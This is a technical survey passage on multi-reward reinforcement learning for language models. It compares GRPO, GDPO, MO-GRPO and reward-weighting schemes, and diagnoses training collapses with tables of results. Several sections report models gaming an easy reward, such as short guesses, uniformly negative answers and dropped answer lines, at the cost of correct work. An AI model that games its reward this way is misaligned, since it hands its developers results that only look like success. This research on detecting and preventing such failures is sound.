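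A collapse can also come with a sudden rise in entropy. When Wang, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on geometry problems, the reward dropped sharply while entropy and the gradients spiked. They attribute this partly to vanishing advantages, which make updates noisier because fewer responses contribute to each one. They show only one such run and no comparison that isolates the cause. Verma lists an entropy collapse followed by an explosion as a single symptom, and recommends checking the spread of rewards and the response length alongside it.

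### Sampling and training software that disagree

Most projects use one program to generate responses quickly and another to calculate the updates. Both load the same model, but they add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The second program therefore calculates updates from different probabilities than the ones used to generate the responses.

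*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the effect by building a sampling program whose probabilities exactly match the training program's. The first comparison used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that makes one update per batch and does not clip. With an ordinary sampling program, a 30-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate after step 280, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching program, the score reached 0.534.

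The second comparison used GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B. With matching software, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. With the ordinary software, training failed in both usual set-ups, which differ in which program provides the old probability for GRPO's ratio. When the training program recalculated this probability, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after about step 1,665. When the sampling program supplied it, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero.

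The usual warning signs were unreliable. In the run that ended near zero, KL divergence estimates stayed close to those of the healthy run for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. The average disagreement between the programs was small, but for some tokens one program's probability was nearly 2.7 times the other's. In a separate check on the first 10 steps of training on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantages, compared with none when the software matched.

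The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks a token passes through. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why correcting for the disagreement is difficult. The standard correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities, which they write as

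$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where *p* is the training program's probability and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. With ε = 1, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with *p* = 0.99 but 2.55 for one with *p* = 0.1. A few very large ratios can dominate an update, so developers cap them and accept some bias.

In the GRPO experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, the best correction capped the ratio for individual tokens and discarded whole responses on which the programs differed too much. Training with this correction closely tracked the run with matching software. A developer who suspects a mismatch can therefore test for it by applying the correction, without building a new sampling program.

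### Answers cut off by a length limit

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) reports a legal-reasoning experiment in which the model lost the required format instead of over-learning it. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal questions, with eight rollouts per question. They prompted the model to end its response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but did not reward it for following this instruction or answering correctly. The reward depended only on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3.

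The table compares the model before and after 476 training steps on 320 held-out questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Responses with the required answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy among those responses | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The missing answer lines account for the whole fall in accuracy. After training, 10.9% of responses contained an answer and 65.7% of those answers were correct, so the earlier formula for strict parsers gives a measured accuracy of 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072. Sahoo and Shenk do not conclude that the model kept its legal ability, because only about 35 responses contained an answer. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the trained model answered only five.

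Responses could contain at most 256 tokens in both training and testing. Their average length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 over the second half of training, and ended at exactly 256. The reward for length kept increasing up to about 308 words, far more than would fit. The answer had to come last, so a response that ran into the limit was cut off before giving it.

The model may still have been working toward an answer when the limit cut it off, or it may have learned not to give one. Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal policy under their reward. But the proof assumes that responses can earn as much with an answer as without one, and under that assumption a long response that does answer is also optimal. The reward by itself therefore favored neither keeping the answer line nor leaving it out. Retesting the trained model with a higher limit would show which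 explanation is right, but Sahoo and Shenk leave this to future work.

They suggest asking for the answer first and stopping the length reward below the limit. They also recommend rewarding correctness or penalising a missing answer, so a format reward might have helped here. No format reward was involved in this collapse. The length reward was easy to earn, and pursuing it left responses without an answer.

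### Telling the causes apart

Before looking for a cause in the training, a developer should rule out a change in the test. Verma recommends checking the sample size, the sampling settings and the code that extracts answers. If accuracy falls under a strict parser but holds steady under a lenient one, the model has dropped or moved the tags but can still solve the problems. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* recalculates the advantages under each checker and counts how many change sign.

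The spread of each reward within groups is worth logging along with its average. Wang, whose household agents collapsed under a reward for predicting observations, recorded only that reward's averages and so could not directly measure its share of the spread. An early-warning rule based on the idea that a reward is dangerous while its variation dominates the advantages still detected all three collapses in a held-out test. It warned of them 13 to 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs.

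The table lists the pattern expected in the logs for each cause and an intervention that would help distinguish it from the others. Some entries are predictions based on the mechanism, because few of these runs recorded every curve.

| Cause | Each reward, and accuracy under a lenient parser | Silent groups | Entropy and response length | Likelihood of correct responses | Separating intervention |
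|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by an easy reward | Easy reward rises; correctness falls under both parsers | May rise once responses become alike | Length may shift towards what the easy reward favors; entropy may fall | Falls for careful solutions | Restart from a checkpoint before the fall, with the correctness reward alone |
| Growth of silent groups | Correctness levels off under both parsers | Rise, with mean correctness near 0 or 1 | No typical pattern | Changes little | Switch to problems that the model solves some of the time |
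| Lazy likelihood displacement | Correctness rises, then drops abruptly | No typical pattern before the drop | Entropy surges; length stays steady | Falls while the reward is still rising | Penalise falls in the likelihood of correct responses |
| Loss of entropy | Correctness levels off, sometimes at a high level | Rise | Entropy falls early; length may not change | Rises, as does that of repeated wrong responses | Resample silent problems with more randomness and see whether the results vary |
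| Sampling–training mismatch | Rewards may fall together, without a clear spike in the loss | No typical pattern | No reliable sign | Differs between the two programs for the same tokens | Use matching software, or cap token ratios and discard badly mismatched responses |
| Truncation | Format and correctness fall together; a lenient parser recovers little if the answer is missing | May rise if most responses lose their answers | Length gathers at the limit | May not change for answers that still fit | Test the same checkpoint with a higher limit |

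## Normalising each reward separately

Adding rewards before standardising them hides which reward a response earned. Liu and colleagues address this with GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which standardises each reward before adding them. It changes only how GRPO calculates advantages. GDPO usually did better than GRPO in their tests, but it does not make correctness more important than format. A closely related method collapsed when an easy reward competed directly with correctness.

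### The three steps of GDPO

GDPO first applies GRPO's formula to each reward on its own. For reward *k* and response *i*,

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

It then adds the results, with weights if the developer wants them, to get $S_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}$. The last step standardises these sums over all the responses in the batch, whichever prompt they answer:

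$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(S) + \epsilon}$$

The table applies the first two steps, with equal weights, to the earlier group of eight with one correct answer.

| Response | Number | GRPO advantage | Correctness part | Format part | Sum under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no tags | 1 | +0.77 | +2.65 | −1.00 | +1.65 |
| Wrong, with tags | 4 | +0.77 | −0.38 | +1.00 | +0.62 |
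| Wrong, no tags | 3 | −1.29 | −0.38 | −1.00 | −1.38 |

The correct response now gets 2.6 times the advantage of a wrong response with tags, whereas GRPO gave them the same advantage. But the four wrong responses with tags still have positive advantages that add up to +2.49, more than the correct response gets. The update favours tags 1.5 times as strongly as correctness, down from four times under GRPO.

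The batch step does not alter these proportions. The sums in every group already average zero, so the step only divides all the advantages in the batch by the same number. This keeps their size steady as developers add rewards, and some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without it. The step also partly compensates for groups whose rewards do not vary. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single reward, if *M* of *B* groups have any variation, the step multiplies their advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$, which is 1.41 when half the groups have none.

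GDPO keeps more of the differences between groups than GRPO does. With two rewards that are each 0 or 1, groups of four responses can produce 14 different sets of advantages before the batch step, compared with 7 under GRPO. GDPO still loses some information, though. Liu and colleagues write that it gives non-zero advantages to the earlier group of three responses with equal totals, but if the rewards have equal weights, that group's advantages are still all zero.

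Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed the first two steps in 2025 as MO-GRPO, which has no weights or batch step. They prove that in very large groups each of *K* uncorrelated rewards has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, however much the rewards vary. With two rewards, the correlations are equal even if the rewards are correlated with each other. In the group above, both are 0.56, whereas under GRPO they were 0.77 for format and 0.29 for correctness. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant has no effect in MO-GRPO, so developers can combine scores that use different scales without tuning those scales.

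### The weights hidden in the formula

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong et al., 2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, and that conflicting rewards still compete within one update. The algebra supports the first point, because dividing a reward by its standard deviation σ is the same as giving it a weight of 1/σ. Within one group, GDPO is therefore a weighted sum whose weights depend on the responses. In the example, the weights are 3.02 for correctness and 2.00 for format, so GRPO with a format weight of 0.66 would give this group's advantages the same proportions.

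For a reward of 0 or 1 that a share *p* of the group earns, the implicit weight is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

After a pass/fail reward is normalised, the gap between a success and a failure is smallest when half the responses succeed, and it grows symmetrically as the success rate moves towards 0 or 1. In a group of eight, the gap is 2.00 for four successes and 3.02 for either one or seven. GDPO can therefore change the relative weight of two pass/fail rewards by at most a factor of 1.5 in groups of eight, or about 2 in groups of sixteen. It has much more effect when the rewards have very different ranges.

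The symmetry of the formula also explains why equalising the rewards does not give correctness priority. A low success rate raises the weight on correctness early in training, when correct answers are rare. Later, the same rule raises the weight on format because format *failures* are rare. Suppose that four of eight responses are correct and that all but one, a correct response, have the tags:

| Response | Number | GRPO advantage | Sum under GDPO |
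|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with tags | 3 | +1.29 | +1.38 |
| Correct, no tags | 1 | −0.77 | −1.65 |
| Wrong, with tags | 4 | −0.77 | −0.62 |

GRPO treats a correct answer without tags the same as a wrong answer with tags. GDPO penalises the correct answer without tags more than twice as heavily as the wrong answer with tags, which is the opposite of what a developer who cares mainly about correctness would want.

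Normalising a nearly saturated reward separately can also magnify noise. If a continuous score is 0.900 for half the responses and 0.901 for the other half, the advantages become −1 and +1, just as they would for scores of 0 and 1, even though the difference of 0.001 may mean nothing. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower limit on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate that is, other things being equal, inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. GRPO on summed rewards has this problem only when the total varies little, but GDPO can have it when any single reward varies little.

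The small constant in the denominator does little to stabilise the normalised reward. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which trains with GDPO, relies on it to stabilise a format reward that barely varies within a group. The constant prevents division by zero when every response has the right format, but if one of eight fails, the standard deviation is 0.33 and a constant of 0.000001 has no visible effect. The paper also describes a risk in GRPO. When two rewards are negatively correlated, their sum may hardly vary, so GRPO can divide by a very small number even though each reward varies a lot.

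GDPO makes developers' weights more effective because it applies them after standardising each reward. In the earlier group with no correct answer, the format weight had no effect under GRPO. Under GDPO, a format weight of 0.1 shrinks that group's advantages from ±1 to ±0.1. The batch step then scales these groups together with the ones where correctness varies. The weight would cancel again only if correctness didn't vary within any group in the batch.

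### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO with the two rewards from *ToolRL*. They trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps, with four rollouts per prompt, and evaluated them on version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Each result is an average over five runs.

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
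| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO had better final results on both measures for both models, though the larger model's format gain was only 0.6 points. GRPO did not collapse here, so the table doesn't show that GDPO prevents collapse.

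In this task, GDPO strengthens the effect of the format reward. In the earlier example, four responses score 3, 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5 for correctness, and only one of the middle two has the right format. Under GRPO, the format point changes the advantage by 0.57, compared with a difference of 2.58 between the best and worst responses. Under GDPO, the format point changes it by 2.31, and the difference between best and worst is 2.75. The half-right response in the correct format now gets +1.96, while the fully correct response without it gets +0.57. GDPO cancels the extra weight that the designers of the reward deliberately gave to correctness. Accuracy still rose, so learning the format evidently did not interfere much with learning to call the right tools.

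Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-3B and found a much larger gain in format, from 64.4% with summed rewards to 93.8% with GDPO. Accuracy rose from 27.8% to 36.4% when they scored answers in the style of the training reward, but only from 51.3% to 52.1% under the leaderboard's rules. Their formula for GDPO applies the last standardisation within each group instead of across the batch, so they may not have tested quite the same algorithm.

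On multiple-choice science questions, their results were mixed. The table shows the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format.

| Model | Test | Rewards added | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | ScienceQA | 54.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | GPQA | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ScienceQA | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPQA | 21.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ScienceQA | 83.6% | 82.8% |
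| Qwen2.5-3B | GPQA | 27.5% | 26.8% |

Only DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, which never produced the required format before training, clearly benefited. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, both methods lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 33.9% to 29.9%.

### Mathematics and code

In mathematics, the easy reward was for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three models, with these accuracies:

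| Test | R1-1.5B, GRPO | R1-1.5B, GDPO | R1-7B, GRPO | R1-7B, GDPO | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Qwen3-4B, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83.6% | 86.2% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| AIME | 23.1% | 29.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| AMC | 64.5% | 69.0% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Minerva | 43.5% | 44.0% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
| Olympiad Bench | 44.3% | 46.6% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 66.8% | 67.5% |

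GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four, and tied in one. The smallest model was more accurate with GDPO on every test, while most differences for the other two models were under a point. Fewer responses exceeded the length limit with GDPO in all fifteen comparisons, so it did not gain accuracy by letting the models write more.

The conflict between length and correctness remained, however. All three models were less accurate on AIME after GDPO than before training, and Qwen3-4B fell from 63.7% to 56.9%. The smallest model's correctness dipped early under both methods, and GDPO's advantage was a fuller recovery afterwards.

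The code experiments trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on two or three rewards. The first was the share of test cases a program passed. The second rewarded a short response, but only if the program passed every test. Some runs added a third reward for a program that ran without errors. The table gives the average share of test cases passed.

| Problem set | Two rewards, GRPO | Two rewards, GDPO | Three rewards, GRPO | Three rewards, GDPO |
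|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2% | 68.3% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| CodeContests | 63.2% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Codeforces | 68.1% | 71.2% | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| Taco | 45.1% | 48.4% | 44.4% | 45.1% |

With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four sets. With three, that lead almost disappeared, but GDPO produced shorter responses and fewer programs with errors. Adding the third reward lowered the pass rate under GDPO on every set but raised it under GRPO on three of them.

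Liang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in tool calling when they added format and length rewards to the correctness reward. Correctness dropped clearly under GDPO, while under summed GRPO it stayed fairly stable and the other two rewards improved less. This would be expected if each reward has equal influence on the advantage. By the MO-GRPO theorem, the correlation between correctness and the advantage falls from 0.71 with two uncorrelated rewards to 0.58 with three.

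### Translation

Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on translation from English, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more between responses, so it dominated the sum. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B in some cases answered entirely in English instead of Japanese, and the Japanese readability formula scored these answers as very easy to read.

When the target language was Chinese, 14.7% of the untrained model's outputs were in another language. This share rose to 68.7% under GRPO and fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO. In comparisons with the untrained model's translations, a separate language model chose GRPO's 33.2% of the time and MO-GRPO's 71.7%. These differences are much larger than any between GRPO and GDPO in mathematics or code.

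Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers repaired the reward. When they added a large penalty for non-Chinese text, only 1.2% of GRPO's outputs were in the wrong language, and its preference rate rose to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. In another test, they standardised the rewards using a fixed mean and standard deviation from older data, which worked nearly as well as MO-GRPO. They conclude that giving each reward a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating that scale for every group.

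MO-GRPO can also fail to improve either of two conflicting rewards. In an instruction-following test, one reward model tended to give long answers higher scores, while a second reward was higher for answers close to a reference length. After MO-GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B scored almost the same on both rewards as it had before training. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome when the conflicting rewards are equally important. They also warn that equal weighting is unsuitable when one objective has priority, as correctness usually does.

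### Removing the division by the standard deviation

A simpler change is to skip the division, as Dr. GRPO does. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling test, the model trained this way matched GDPO's correctness reward during training but ended with 0% of its responses in the correct format. But Wang found that the same change prevented collapse in household agents rewarded for predicting observations.

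Wang's agents trained with the prediction reward completed 51.6% of the ALFWorld tasks without the division and 1.0% with it, averaged over the last six checks during training. Agents trained with the division but no prediction reward completed 49.5%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, removing the division raised success from 1.0% to 59.4%. The prediction reward did not improve results on ALFWorld, where agents trained without either the division or the prediction reward completed 52.6% of the tasks.

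The results differ mainly because the smaller reward was useful in one task and harmful in the other. In ALFWorld, success earned 10 points and prediction earned at most 0.1 per step, but the division amplified the prediction reward whenever every attempt in a group failed. Without the division, the advantages in those groups stayed around 0.1, so the agents gained little by seeking out predictable situations.

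In tool calling, the model needed to learn the format, but the format reward was the smaller one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model initially used the correct format in under 5% of its test responses, and a format point was equal to only a sixth of the range of the correctness reward. In the earlier group of four equally correct responses, the one in the right format had an advantage 2.31 higher than the others. Without division by the standard deviation, that difference is 1, while responses to another prompt may differ by 4.5 in correctness. The format signal was therefore probably too weak to have an effect within 100 steps.

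*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes a case where the amplification might help. The method rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers and adds a small auxiliary reward. When all the answers agree, only the auxiliary reward varies, and normalisation turns its small differences into a full-sized update for a group that would otherwise have produced none. Whether that update helps depends on whether the auxiliary reward favours better responses.

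Wang also normalised the prediction reward separately, as in GDPO, with its contribution limited to the chosen weight. This prevented the collapse but did not restore performance. In a final test on 140 household tasks, two runs with this change scored 27.9% and 32.1%, while the matching runs without the prediction reward scored 42.9% and 40.7%. The size of the loss is uncertain with only two runs, but the lower scores are consistent with the idea that separate normalisation still amplifies an unhelpful reward.

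An algorithm that standardises advantages over the whole batch, but not within groups, avoided the collapse. It ended at 48.4%, against 55.2% without the prediction reward. Another algorithm, which formed its groups differently but still divided by their standard deviation, collapsed. Each result comes from a single run, but together they suggest that GDPO's first step, normalising within groups, is riskier than its last, normalising over the batch.

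### When the rewards compete directly

Neither remedy worked in Li and colleagues' experiments, where the easy reward had the same range as the correctness reward and earning it often made a correct answer impossible. The table gives pass@4 on held-out problems.

| Easy reward | Model | Correctness only | GRPO, rewards added | Dr. GRPO, rewards added | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer under 200 tokens | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.174 | 0.151 |
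| Answer under 200 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.217 |
| Negative final answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Negative final answer | Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| Program under 60 ms | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.132 | 0.148 |
| Program under 60 ms | Qwen3-4B | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.391 | 0.372 |
| Program under 3 ms | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
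| Program under 3 ms | Qwen3-4B | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.075 | 0.123 |

MO-GRPO did slightly better than GRPO in six of the eight cases, but its results never came close to those from training on correctness alone. With the brevity reward, both models again ended up writing answers of about nine tokens.

Separate normalisation can even rank a careful solution below wrong guesses once guesses are common. Suppose seven of eight responses are short guesses, one of them correct by luck, and the eighth is a long, correct solution. GRPO, which adds the rewards before normalising, gives the long solution the same advantage as each wrong guess, −0.38. MO-GRPO gives the long solution −0.91 and each wrong guess only −0.20, because normalising each reward separately heavily penalises the only long response in the group.

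Li and colleagues did not test GDPO. Its batch step could not reverse this ordering, because it divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. With equal weights, GDPO would probably have collapsed too. It probably held up better in mathematics because many correct solutions could fit within the 4,000-token limit used there.

### Four failed runs on a search agent

Verma also tried normalising each reward separately on the search agent with five rewards, in a design called Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization (GDPO). Liu and colleagues' method has the same abbreviation, but Verma developed this design independently and treats the two as distinct.

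None of the four versions beat the existing agent. The first normalised the five rewards separately and failed. The second used rewards for search strategy and crashed or became unstable. The third added a correctness condition to those rewards and ran out of memory at about step 213 without learning anything. The fourth was meant to reward only useful extra effort and had not improved by about step 250.

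Verma blames correlations between the rewards. Good searches tend to produce well-supported answers but also cost more, so the separately normalised rewards for answer quality and search cost push in opposite directions. Only a negative correlation would cause this conflict, because two rewards that rise together reinforce each other.

Verma's other diagnosis, dilution, follows more directly from the method. If five rewards are uncorrelated and have equal weight, the correlation between correctness and the advantage is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. The correctness reward then has no more influence than the penalty for a repeated search.

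These runs are weak evidence against separate normalisation in general. Two of the four had a technical failure or became unstable, and the agent they were compared with also used a correctness condition and a method for controlling entropy. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses Liu and colleagues' GDPO to train a search agent, so researchers have not ruled out the approach for this kind of task. A fairer test would train the same agent with the same rewards and entropy control, and change only whether the rewards are normalised before or after they are added together.

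## Choosing weights and changing them during training

Separate normalisation gives the rewards roughly equal influence, so a developer who cares more about correctness still has to choose weights. Fixed weights can work, but the safe values depend on how often the model solves each problem. Several newer methods therefore change the weights during training, usually by lowering the weight of a reward the model already earns. Their reported gains are mostly modest, and many come from a single training run.

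### Fixed weights

In their mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward in steps from 1.0 to 0.25. Only the lowest weight had a clear effect. They explain that when one reward is much easier than another, the model often maximises the easier one unless the weights differ enough to offset the gap in difficulty. Even a large difference in weights may not be enough.

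In runs with conflicting rewards on Qwen3-1.7B, Li and colleagues varied the weight of the reward for negative answers between 0.1 and 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but none prevented it. Every run ended with almost all answers negative and 2% to 3% correct, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone.

They also trained both Qwen models with a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the easy reward. The last two columns below apply those weights to the held-out results to compare each trained model's average reward with that of the model trained on correctness alone.

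| Easy reward | Model | Pass@4, equal weights | Pass@4, 0.9 and 0.1 | Pass@4, correctness only | Weighted reward, 0.9 and 0.1 | Weighted reward, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer under 200 tokens | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.138 | 0.202 | 0.481 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Answer under 200 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.634 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Negative final answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.481 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
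| Negative final answer | Qwen3-4B | 0.041 | 0.616 | 0.634 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The 0.9/0.1 split prevented the collapse in only one of the four cases. In the other three, the collapsed model earned less weighted reward than the model trained on correctness alone. The weights therefore made careful work the better policy, but training did not reach it.

The starting point helps explain this. Before training, Qwen3-4B earned an average weighted reward of only 0.05 with the brevity reward, because it rarely finished an answer within the token cap. Switching to bare guesses raised that to 0.28, a large improvement that the model could find early. Before training, the model was also correct on only 5% of single attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, about two-thirds of its groups of eight would have contained no correct answer, and the size of the easy reward's weight has no effect in such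 groups under GRPO. Qwen3-4B may have avoided the negative-answer shortcut because it earned less, about 0.13, since negative guesses are rarely correct.

Rubric Dropout, which randomly omits the easy reward, produced a similar pattern. It gives each group a 50% chance of being scored on correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, Qwen3-4B kept a single-attempt accuracy of 0.488, close to the 0.503 from correctness-only training. With the brevity reward, its accuracy ended at 0.203. Qwen3-1.7B did badly with either reward.

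### How the safe weight depends on difficulty

In the three-action model of Li and colleagues, one can calculate how much weight correctness needs. Recall that η is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and that ρ is the chance that a worked solution is correct in the remaining cases. With a weight of $w_c$ on correctness and $w_e$ on the easy reward, the average rewards of a guess and a worked solution differ by

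$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{guess}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{worked}}] = (1-\eta)(w_e - \rho\,w_c)$$

The worked solution earns more when $w_c/w_e$ is greater than 1/ρ. This threshold is exact for Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. The correctness weight must be more than twice the easy reward's weight at ρ = 0.5, and more than fifty times at ρ = 0.02.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the threshold and can make it depend on the starting policy. Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe ratio of the easy reward's weight to the correctness weight for groups of eight responses, assuming no response can earn both rewards. One of their two starting policies for GRPO produced 85% worked solutions, and the other produced 60% guesses.

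| ρ | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, starting with mostly worked solutions | GRPO, starting with mostly guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | None found |

Dividing by the standard deviation thus makes GRPO more tolerant of the easy reward on problems that careful work usually solves, and less tolerant on hard ones. For ρ of 0.2 or less, guesses took over from both starting policies even when the easy reward had a thousandth of the weight. In a version where 10% of responses could earn both rewards, however, the policy settled at a mix of 74% guesses and 26% worked solutions with ρ = 0.7 and a relative weight of 0.9.

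A training set contains problems of many difficulties, so a single weight that is safe for all of them would have to be safe for the hardest. But the calculation treats each problem as having its own policy. In a real model, habits learned on easier problems may carry over to harder ones, and the habit of guessing may carry over too.

For tags, the required weight depends on how often careful work breaks the format. The earlier comparison between guessing and careful work becomes, with weights,

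$$w_f\,(f_{\text{guess}} - f_{\text{worked}}) > w_c\,(c_{\text{worked}} - c_{\text{guess}})$$

where *f* and *c* are the probabilities of earning the format and correctness rewards. When this holds, guessing earns more. In the earlier example with a tight token limit, careful work was 25 percentage points more accurate than guessing but carried the tags 40 points less often. Careful work therefore earns more once the format weight falls below 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 of the correctness weight. If careful work lost the tags only 2 points more often, format could have up to 12.5 times the weight of correctness before guessing paid better. A conventional format reward therefore leaves a wide margin for error, unless something like truncation makes careful work lose its tags.

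### Schedules set in advance

The weights can change on a schedule during training instead of staying at a single compromise value. Qian and colleagues tried two schedules with their tool-calling rewards. One emphasized format at first and then switched abruptly to correctness, while the other shifted the emphasis gradually over the whole run. The gradual schedule worked better.

This kind of schedule assumes that the developer knows which reward the model will learn first, and when. In the tool-calling run that He and colleagues examined, correctness levelled off before format began to rise quickly. Shifting weight to correctness at a fixed step could weaken the format reward just as the model was starting to learn from it.

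### Rules that respond to the rewards

He and colleagues' method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), instead recalculates the weights from the rewards in every batch. It uses the coefficient of variation, which is a reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. Each reward's weight is its share of the total:

$$\omega_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l/\mu_l}$$

With GRPO, SAW applies these weights to the rewards before adding the rewards together. With GDPO, it multiplies the weights by the number of rewards and applies them to the separately normalised advantages. If a reward can be zero or negative, SAW first subtracts that reward's lowest possible value. Developers can also multiply the result by a fixed priority for each reward.

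*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* proposes SA-MRPO (Saturation Aware Advantage Reweighting for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization), which reduces a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. If $s_k$ is the batch average rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible reward and 1 the highest, the weight is

$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}$$

The developer chooses the starting weight $w_k$ and the exponent γ. The method is otherwise the same as GDPO, so setting γ = 0 gives GDPO. A larger γ shifts more weight to the reward with more room to improve.

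Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, calculate weights within each group rather than over the batch. Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization (DVAO) weights each normalised reward by its standard deviation in the group:

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l}$$

To compare the rules, suppose 95% of the responses in a batch earn the format reward and 20% earn the correctness reward. For a reward of 0 or 1 with mean *p*, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. The coefficient is 0.23 for format and 2 for correctness, so SAW gives format a share of 0.23 / 2.23 = 0.10.

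| Rule | Share for format | Share for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SAW | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| DVAO, in a group with the same averages | 0.35 | 0.65 |

DVAO is closer to ordinary GRPO than these shares suggest. Multiplying a normalised reward by its standard deviation undoes the normalisation, which leaves

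$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i}-\bar{r}_k)}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l}$$

When GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing, its advantage has the same numerator, but the denominator is the standard deviation of the summed reward. DVAO therefore ranks the responses in a group exactly as GRPO does and only makes the advantages smaller, unless the rewards are perfectly correlated. Jiang and colleagues prove this bound and present it as a source of stability.

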